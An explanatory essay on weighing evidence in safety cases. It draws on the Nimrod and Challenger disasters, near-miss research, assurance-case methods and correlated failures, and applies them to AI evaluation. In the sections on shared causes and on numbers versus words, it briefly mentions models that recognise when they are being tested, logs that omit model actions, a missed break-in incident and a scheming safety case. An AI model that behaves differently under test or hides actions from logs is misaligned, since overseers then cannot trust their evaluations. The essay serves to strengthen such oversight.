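| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, aircraft on operations had about one leak a fortnight |

If the figure in the last row covered all of an aircraft's couplings, about 3,000 Nimrods would have to be in the air day and night for a leak to occur every fortnight. The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected most of these errors. But Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told a conference of nuclear engineers that none of the staff at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew that it existed.

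### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave found that most of those involved in the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They saw the safety case as a way to document what they thought they already knew, so it became a paperwork exercise.

Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence than they thought. An assessor who starts from ignorance and sees 30 years without a certain kind of accident should still put the chance of one in the next five years at about one in seven. This assumes that the aircraft and its use stay the same, but both changed. Engineers added the extra air conditioning in about 1979 and permanent equipment for refuelling in the air in about 1989. Both additions contributed to the fire, so only about 16 years of the record applied to the final design, which raises the chance to nearly one in four. The aircraft were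 also ageing, and the air force had been using them more heavily since the late 1990s.

The fleet's record already included the loss of at least three aircraft in other ways, one of them after a fire that could not be put out. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, the hot-air duct of another Nimrod ruptured. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

### Challenger and the damaged seals

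In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

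The earlier flights were weak evidence about who was right. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss, which would happen 79% of the time even if each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. But the loss of the 25th flight was 1,000 times as probable on the engineers' figure as on the managers'. Someone who was 99% sure of the managers' figure before the first flight, and considered the engineers' figure the only alternative, should have been about 89% sure after the loss that the engineers were right. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights by the time it retired them in 2011.

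A safety officer had also counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought that a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. Because the shuttle did, they wrote, its probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

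The engineers did not all agree. For the shuttle's main engines, managers again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, while the manufacturer's engineers put it at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer said 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made his own estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new kind of failure. A mission takes about 500 seconds, so his guess implied a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

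### How damage became evidence of safety

Hot gas had eroded O-rings on several earlier flights. Officials accepted this partly because those flights had landed safely. The erosion had reached a third of the seal's radius on one flight, and in a laboratory test a seal had failed only when cut one full radius deep. Officials therefore claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a crack appears in a new bridge and goes a third of the way through a beam, the bridge has no safety factor. The seals were not designed to erode, and nobody understood why some eroded more than others, so the next one might erode three times as deeply.

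Likelihood ratios make the mistake easy to see. Suppose a sound design shows erosion on 1% of flights and never fails. A flawed design shows erosion on 30% of flights, and one in ten flights with erosion ends in disaster. If an official records only that a flight landed safely, the likelihood ratio of a flawed design to a sound one is 0.97, which very slightly favours the sound design. If she also records erosion on that flight, the ratio is 27, which is strong evidence that the design is flawed.

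NASA made a similar mistake with cracked turbine blades in the main engines. The US aviation regulator counts a crack as a failure. NASA first limited the blades to 1,375 seconds of running at full power, the point at which the earliest crack had appeared. When that rule looked weak, officials argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but the only evidence was three engines that had run for a long time with a few cracked blades. Anyone who relies on a failure-free record therefore needs to check whether the definition of failure changed while the record was growing.

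### What inquiries cannot show

An inquiry begins with an accident, so its findings do not show how common the same faults are where no accident has happened. Suppose 80% of aircraft that crash have a box-ticking safety case. If 80% of aircraft that never crash have one too, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not help predict which aircraft will crash. Haddon-Cave found similar weaknesses in other military safety cases, and in evidence given to an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. This shows that the weaknesses were widespread, but not how much they raise the risk.

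Feynman partly addressed this problem by examining parts of the shuttle that had worked. All three main engines performed perfectly on Challenger's last flight, yet he found the same gradual weakening of standards in how NASA certified them. He did not find it in the shuttle's computer software. This makes it more plausible that NASA's safety standards had slipped in several places, though he studied only one organisation after one disaster.

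Hindsight is the other difficulty, because people who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were. A reader of the Nimrod review knows that H73 was the hazard that mattered, but in 2004 it was one entry among many. According to Army Technology, the leader of the ministry's project team told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable" and should have graded it higher. He might have answered differently if another hazard had destroyed the aircraft.

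Even with hindsight, investigators disagreed about the cause. The air force's investigators thought an overflow during refuelling and a leaking coupling were equally probable sources of the fuel. Haddon-Cave, who had new evidence, thought an overflow was the most likely source and rejected the coroner's view.

Some of the findings hardly depend on hindsight, though. In 2005 anyone could have learned that QinetiQ had not read the reports, or looked in the bay and seen that it had no fire extinguisher. These findings are the strongest reasons to think confidence in the Nimrod was unjustified at the time. Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident is plausible but harder to establish. It depends on how often careful assessors catch a hazard like H73, and we can't learn that from a single accident.

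### Experiments on near misses

Experiments can avoid some of these problems because researchers decide who sees which information. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. They argue that managers count such events as successes and so feel safer, even if the statistical risk is the same. In one experiment, they showed participants data on failures and gave only one group a paragraph about near misses. Any systematic difference between the groups' choices would therefore come from that paragraph.

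*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) continued this work. Its main finding, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), is that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger the next time and make riskier decisions. Expertise does not seem to prevent this. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* describes studies of floods and hurricanes in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

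However, a lucky escape can be evidence. If an engineer has no idea how often an eroded seal fails, and then sees three hold, she should lower her estimate of the chance that the next one fails from 50% to 20%. She should also raise her estimate of how often seals erode. It is a mistake to make only the first change. It is also a mistake to lower the failure estimate this much when good statistics already exist, because a few more escapes should then hardly affect it.

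The effect also depends on the kind of near miss. Dillon writes in *Close encounters* that a narrow escape may make people either more or less likely to prepare for the next disaster. She describes a field study of two hurricanes in 1996, the first of which missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina. The researchers found no sign that people then took the second less seriously. An organisation might therefore get more from its near misses by describing them as disasters that almost happened, though this would not supply the missing statistics.

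### How practitioners judge assurance cases

Most professional assessors have to judge a written argument, not a storm or a rocket. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems, in industries such as cars, defence and aviation. On average they had 16 years' experience of assurance work. They had used these methods:

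| Method | People who had used it |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent experts | 19 |
| Searching for defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists, often based on published standards | 9 |
| Questioning each step of the reasoning in turn | 5 |
| Calculating a level of confidence for a real system | 2 |

All the participants used review, but one thought people relied on it too much. The QinetiQ sign-off shows that a review can mean little if nobody records what the reviewers read.

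Of the 17 people who had not clearly used a calculation method on a real system, 13 knew that such methods existed. One of their reasons for avoiding the methods was that nobody had shown they work. Some thought a number with no basis was worse than no number, because managers and regulators are used to trusting numbers. One imagined telling a regulator that she was 86% confident that a system would not hurt anyone, and then having to prove the 86%. Others did not know what to do with a result. If more work raises the confidence in a case from 0.82 to 0.87, the method gives no way to tell whether that is enough.

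The calculations also take a lot of work. Diemert and colleagues mention a real assurance case with about 500 elements. One published method needs two numbers for each element, about 1,000 in all, and another needs three or four. Experts would have to choose most of these by judgement, and two experts might choose quite different ones. The only participant with a clearly positive opinion had found that experts judge better when they can correct a provisional figure than when they have to produce one from scratch.

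Only six of the 19 said they had used the results of any confidence assessment, numerical or not, to help decide whether to deploy a system, while 14 had used them to communicate with managers and others. This suggests that in practice people often use these assessments more to explain a decision than to make it.

Diemert and colleagues recruited a small sample through their own professional networks. Diemert has published work on defeaters, so people who use defeaters may be overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence of why some experienced people avoid calculation, but the figure of 12 out of 19 may not apply to the whole profession.

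### Whether assurance cases improve judgement

Of the 19 participants, 17 said that assessing confidence had helped their projects. But people who have spent years on a method may overestimate its benefits, and they rarely see how the same project would have gone without it.

Diemert and colleagues compare their results with five earlier studies of practitioners, published between 2008 and 2022. All five used interviews or questionnaires, with between nine and 52 participants, to find out what engineers think of assurance cases. The engineers mostly found them useful for organising evidence and explaining it to others. None of the studies measured whether a reviewer with an assurance case makes better decisions than a reviewer with the same evidence in an ordinary report. This is weak support for a method that regulators in several industries require. Diemert and colleagues call for controlled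 experiments on methods of assessing confidence.

Researchers could test assurance cases by planting flaws in a body of evidence and giving it to all the reviewers, but presenting it as an assurance case to only half of them. They would then compare how many flaws each group caught and how often it raised false alarms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%, they would need about 97 independent reviews in each group. That total of about 194 is more than the 152 participants in all six studies combined, but it is possible for a method in such wide use.

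### Confirmation bias

Critics argue that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, because their authors start from the claim that a system is safe and then collect support for it. Haddon-Cave called many military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" for this reason, and warned that large, complicated diagrams of an argument can mislead people. He still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly, but wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that authors would think about managing risks instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the people who operate and maintain a system to play a major part in writing them.

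Supporters of defeaters reply that deliberately searching for reasons to doubt a claim counters the bias. One practitioner whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed had worked on a safety case for each release of a product. When the team first searched for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had never noticed, about 12 of which were hard to fix. But the team had no comparison group, and a fresh review of another kind might have found some of the same problems.

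Practitioners also described difficulties with the method. They have no clear rule for when to stop searching. Authors can often reword a positive claim as a defeater and then resolve it, which makes the case look more thoroughly tested than it is. Some people worry about leaving resolved defeaters in the final version, because readers who don't know the method may take them as signs of weakness.

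In the Nimrod case, BAE Systems had already identified the fatal hazard, H73, so a longer list of doubts would not have been enough. A rule that the top claim is unsupported while any doubt remains open would have helped more, since 40% of the hazards were open when BAE Systems handed over its work. But such a rule can't stop people from closing doubts badly, as the ministry's team later did when it called H73 "Tolerable".

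It probably matters who looks for the errors. Feynman thought NASA checked the shuttle's software to the highest standard. A separate verification group took what he called an "adversary attitude" to the developers and tested each program as a customer would test a finished product. In all the years of programming, the group had found only about six unexpected errors at that stage, and NASA studied the origin of each one. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle programme. Feynman objected that even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

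## How to combine tests, incidents and audits

Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that a system is unsafe. Red teaming then finds no serious failure, the deployment record contains none, and an auditor gives a favourable report. These results have likelihood ratios of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. If they are independent, she can multiply the ratios, and by Bayes' rule the odds that the system is unsafe fall to

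0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.14 to 1,

a probability of about 12%.

The checks are independent if unsafe systems that pass one are no more likely than other unsafe systems to pass the next, and the same is true of safe systems. If the checks aren't independent, she has to ask what each result adds to the earlier ones. If every system that passed the red teaming would also have had a clean deployment record and a good audit, those two results add nothing, so their ratios are 1 and the probability that the system is unsafe is 29%.

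Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. Suppose 30% of unsafe systems have a kind of fault that leaves no trace in the developer's logs, and that the red team, the staff who look for incidents and the auditor all work from those logs. Such a system passes all three checks. If safe systems always pass, and each check has the same ratio as before, the results are:

| How the three results are related | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is unsafe |
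|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.14 | 12% |
| All miss the same 30% of unsafe systems | 0.32 | 24% |
| The weaker two repeat the strongest | 0.40 | 29% |

In the middle case, further checks of the same logs could never bring the probability below 23%.

### Shared causes of error

A shared cause of error is a single defect that makes several pieces of evidence misleading at once, and even an uncommon one can matter a great deal. Suppose three arguments for a system's safety are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong about 1 time in 8,000. Now suppose each is still wrong 5% of the time, but 2% of the time a shared cause makes all three wrong together. Even if their other errors are independent, all three are now wrong about 1 time in 50, 160 times as often. Adding a fourth argument with the same weakness would hardly lower that rate, because the shared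 cause would make it wrong too.

Reliability engineers call the share of a component's failures that have a common cause the beta factor. In this example it is 40%, because the shared cause accounts for two of the five percentage points. If it were 2%, all three arguments would still be wrong at once about 1 time in 900. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), safety engineers estimate the beta factor with a structured checklist. The paper argues that the problem is worse for AI because different systems are often built on the same underlying model.

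A checklist for AI might start with these causes:

| Shared cause | Evidence it could distort | Evidence that might escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that omit some of what a model did | Incident searches and audits of the logs | Reports from people outside the company |
| The same test prompts | The developer's tests and an auditor's repeat of them | Tests with new prompts, and real use |
| Models that recognise tests | Tests, red teaming and many audits | Deployment records |
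| The same AI grader | Test scores and automated incident searches | People checking a random sample |

Anthropic missed the fourth incident when it first searched for break-ins, because its set of 141,000 transcripts was incomplete. Even a fully independent auditor would have missed it if she had worked from the same set.

The last column can help an assessor choose which evidence to collect next. If her main worry is that a model recognises when it is being tested, a deployment record may be more useful than another round of tests, provided that people notice and report failures.

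### Programs that fail together

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

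Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as we would expect from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, where we would expect fewer than one, and eight failed together on two tests.

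About half of the faults affected more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. This mistake made one version fail 37 times, and each time another version with the same mistake failed too. The shared faults involved programmers from both universities, so having the same teachers is unlikely to explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove one programmer's odd slips more easily than shared misunderstandings.

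The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, but the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson concluded only that writing several versions may help less than it would if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program, now that language models can write them cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, their mistakes may overlap even more than the students' did. The same problem could arise when a developer has one model grade each answer three times and takes the majority verdict.

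Assessors can measure how much their methods' blind spots overlap by planting faults and counting how many all the methods miss. Suppose a red team finds 60 of 100 planted faults and an auditor finds 50. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 20 of the same faults. If they actually both miss 35, and neither raises false alarms, the assessor should use a combined likelihood ratio of 0.35 instead of 0.20 when neither finds a fault. This works well for modest claims if real faults resemble the planted ones. But to show with 95% confidence that three methods together miss no more than 1 fault in 8,000, the assessor would need to plant about 24,000 faults, and at least one method would have to catch each of them.

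### Arguments with several legs

Safety engineers sometimes support one claim with two separate arguments, called legs, in the hope that one will hold if the other fails. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out how much the second leg helps in a simplified case. The claim is that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg is a long series of tests without a failure, and the other is formal verification, which checks mathematically that the program meets its specification.

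Either leg can mislead. The specification may be wrong, and so may the oracle that judges the test results. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that a wrong specification lets any program pass verification, and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure. Three of their examples leave these amounts of doubt about the claim:

| Example | Verification alone | Testing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
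| The oracle is more likely to be right when the specification is wrong | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| The specification and the oracle tend to be wrong together | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Passing verification suggests that the specification is wrong | 3.4% | 0.04% | 3.3% |

In the first example, the extra leg removes nearly two-thirds of the doubt, and Littlewood and Wright describe the example as reasonably plausible. But its figures imply that the oracle has a 71% chance of being right if the specification is wrong, and only a 38% chance if the specification is right. One would normally expect the opposite, because people usually write the oracle from the specification. In the second example, which is more realistic in this respect, adding verification to testing removes only about a sixth of the doubt.

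In the third example, adding a successful verification makes the doubt almost 90 times as large as it was after testing alone. The expert is almost certain that the specification is right but thinks the program has only about a 1% chance of being perfect. She therefore expects that the program would almost certainly fail verification against a correct specification, but would always pass against a wrong one. A pass is more than 100 times as probable if the specification is wrong, so it raises her doubt about the specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. That doubt also gives her less reason to trust the oracle and the program.

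Littlewood and Wright found this example by a computer search. They say a real expert would be unlikely to hold some of the beliefs it assumes, and they take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. But a similar suspicion is reasonable when an AI system gets a perfect score on a difficult test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that her grading program is broken and flags nothing. If a working grader would flag at least one answer in 95% of tests, even for a safe model, then a test with no flags should raise her estimate to about 17%.

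### Limits that do not need independence

An assessor who doesn't know how her evidence overlaps can still calculate the best and worst cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use these limits, called Fréchet bounds, as part of a new method for calculating confidence in an assurance case. The right calculation depends on whether every part of an argument has to be true or each part is a separate reason to believe the same claim.

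Suppose an argument has *n* parts, and the assessor's confidence in them is *c*₁, …, *cₙ*. If all of them have to be true, her confidence in the whole is at least

*c*₁ + … + *cₙ* − (*n* − 1),

or zero if this is negative. If any one would be enough, it is at least as high as her confidence in the strongest part. With three parts at 95% each, the figures are:

| | Lowest possible confidence | Confidence if independent |
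|---|---|---|
| All three have to be true | 85% | 86% |
| Any one would be enough | 95% | 99.99% |

Independence makes little difference in the first row but a large one in the second. An assessor therefore has to be most careful about shared causes when she uses several arguments to support the same claim. Without evidence that the three arguments have different weaknesses, she can't claim more than the 95% confidence that one of them gives her.

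The bounds also apply to the red-team result, deployment record and audit described at the start. An unsafe system has at most a 40% chance of passing all three checks. If safe systems always pass, the probability that this system is unsafe is therefore at most 29%. If safe systems sometimes fail, the probability could be higher.

The lower bound for separate reasons holds only if the assessor has considered all the evidence before stating her confidence in each part. In Littlewood and Wright's third example, verification changed how much the expert should trust the tests, so her earlier confidence in the testing leg was out of date.

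Part of Bloomfield and Rushby's method assumes independence. When separate reasons support the same claim, they usually multiply the doubts that each leaves. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. They then multiply the resulting 99.5% by the assessor's confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This seems too harsh if the only worry is that the two methods might miss the same code, since the assessor would still have the 95% from testing.

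When each step of an argument depends on the one before, confidence in the whole argument can be estimated by multiplying the confidence levels of the steps. In the cyber safety case, for example, a developer must detect a new kind of attack, revise the case, and then take the model offline. Confidence levels of 48%, 81% and 56% for these steps give an overall confidence of 22%. This calculation is exact if the second and third figures already assume that the earlier steps succeeded.

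### Counterexamples to earlier methods

Numerical methods can give badly wrong results when they combine good evidence with bad. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). When they made small changes to the inventors' own examples, nine of the methods gave implausible results. For the other three, they found no worked example that they could both reproduce and use for a fair test.

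One of their arguments covers 21 hazards. When they changed the evidence about one hazard from strongly favourable to strongly unfavourable, the score for the whole argument fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, which was still acceptable under the method. When they then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08.

In another example, a system is safe if its engineers have listed every hazard and eliminated each one. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence that the list was complete from 85% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89% to 86%.

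Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids such results because they check the logic of an argument before calculating anything. Reviewers would reject a claim with strong evidence against it, so it would never reach the calculation. They also multiply confidence that the engineers have eliminated the listed hazards by confidence that the list is complete, so 90% and 85% give 76.5%.

This deals well with the extreme cases, but milder ones remain a problem. When subclaims cover different hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby take a weighted average of the confidence in each. Suppose reviewers accept 20 such subclaims, with 99% confidence in 19 of them and 70% in the other. With equal weights, the average is 97.6%. But if the system is safe only when all 20 are true, confidence that it is safe cannot exceed 70% and could be as low as 51%. The average is a better measure of how often the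 system will cope with hazards than of whether it will cope with all of them. They also recommend the older, more pessimistic calculations as an extra check, which would expose the weak subclaim.

They say the problem that people can divide hazards differently is contrived, because natural divisions are rarely arbitrary. A simpler remedy is to split a hazard's weight among its parts whenever someone divides it, which leaves the average unchanged.

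A method for scoring arguments about a system can avoid known counterexamples and still give inaccurate results. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different people get similar answers for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with low scores have more accidents. They found much weaker evidence. An experiment with 31 master's students supported one method, and a survey of 21 safety experts supported another.

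### How much work the calculations take

Graydon and Holloway also doubted that assessors could apply these methods to full-sized arguments. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate the work for an argument with about 350 elements:

| Method | Decisions in a typical case | Estimated hours | Decisions in the worst case |
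|---|---|---|---|
| Certus, which describes belief in words or numbers | 390 | 13 | 10,141 |
| Bayesian networks | 480 | 14 | 971 |
| Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates lack of evidence from evidence against a claim | 735 | 26 | 1,716 |

On these estimates, the work would be a small part of most safety projects, but Diemert and Weber calculated the hours from assumed times without measuring anyone doing the work. They allow five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence, which accounts for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. If each judgement took an hour, the total would be about 134 hours. Diemert and Weber also developed Certus, and the one-hour difference between it and Bayesian networks is too small to mean much. The study does not cover Bloomfield and Rushby's method or measure how accurate any method is.

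### When sources conflict

Suppose three auditors conclude that a model cannot give instructions for making a nerve agent, and then a user gets it to do so. If other testers reproduce the result, the auditors' conclusion is false, no matter how many other audits support it.

A claim about how often a model fails may still be supported after a failure is observed. Suppose the claim is that the model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, and it has failed once in 100,000 representative uses. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1 in 21,000, which supports the claim. With one failure in only 10,000 representative uses, the bound would be about 1 in 2,100. The claim could still be true, but the record would not be enough to support it. The assessor would learn less about the rate from a failure that a red team went looking for.

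The same distinction applies to Littlewood and Wright's two legs, testing and verification. One genuine test failure shows that the program is not perfect, even if it passed verification. The program may still fail less than once in 1,000 demands, but the assessor also has to find out why verification missed the fault. If the specification was wrong, the test oracle may be wrong too, and the remaining tests are weaker evidence than they seemed.

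Some conflicts in the evidence are only apparent. An auditor may have examined an older version of the model, or the same version with stricter safeguards. A failed test may be the tester's mistake. Graydon and Holloway point out that even a real flaw may sometimes be best left alone, because a repair could introduce something worse. They add that engineers should find the cause before deciding.

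If an auditor looked for the fault and missed it, the assessor should also trust the auditor's other clean results less. If the auditor had found nine of ten planted faults, as Anna's test did, the expected catch rate would be 83%. Counting the newly discovered fault as an eleventh trial lowers this to 10/13, or 77%. The likelihood ratio of another clean result from the auditor then rises from 0.17 to 0.23, assuming no false alarms.

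A single probability can hide a conflict. If good audits have a combined likelihood ratio of 0.2 and a worrying incident has a ratio of 5, they cancel out. Someone who started with even odds is back at 50%, the same as if she had no evidence, although she now has a specific disagreement to investigate. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use a system called subjective logic, which keeps the two situations apart. It divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* observations for a claim and *s* against it, the usual formulas are

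belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

With no observations, uncertainty is 100%. With eight on each side, belief and disbelief are 44% each and uncertainty is only 11%.

Subjective logic has different rules for combining independent and overlapping evidence, and the assessor has to decide which rule applies. A report with eight favourable observations gives 80% belief. If two such reports are independent, their observations add up to 16 and belief rises to 89%. If they overlap, the rule averages them and belief stays at 80%.

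### Numbers or words

People who combine evidence in words may not notice that they disagree. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, where planners had different ideas of what a "fair chance" of success meant. They would have seen the difference if they had used numbers. But numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement, as happened with NASA managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 for losing a space shuttle.

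A common qualitative method is to grade each part of the evidence and give the whole the lowest grade. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* uses this "weakest link" rule for audits. Strong evidence on one point then can't hide weak evidence on another, as it did in Graydon and Holloway's example with 21 hazards. But the rule doesn't add up small doubts. A claim that depends on 50 subclaims, each with 99% confidence, would still get 99%, although confidence in it could be as low as 50%. The rule also gives no credit for a second, independent source that confirms the first.

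Putting numbers on evidence may be more useful for examining an argument than for deciding whether it is right. Two of the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming tried weighing its evidence with likelihood ratios. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that they found the process valuable but the outputs "not directly useful".

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur suggests that if every piece of evidence had a calculated limit on how much confidence it could justify, reviewers could reject any safety case that claimed more than its evidence allowed. But Kaur has calculated such limits only for clean benchmark results, has no formal rule for combining limits from different kinds of evidence, and is unsure whether the idea would work for real safety cases.

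An assessor often needs only a range for the probability that a system is unsafe, and can check whether her decision changes within it. In the case at the start of this section, that probability was 12% if the evidence was independent and 29% if the weaker results repeated the strongest. If releasing an unsafe system would be less than 2.5 times as bad as delaying a safe one, she should release it at either probability, and if it would be more than about seven times as bad, she should wait at either. Between those values, the decision depends on how much the evidence overlaps, and a new test that does not share the weaknesses of the others may be worth paying for.
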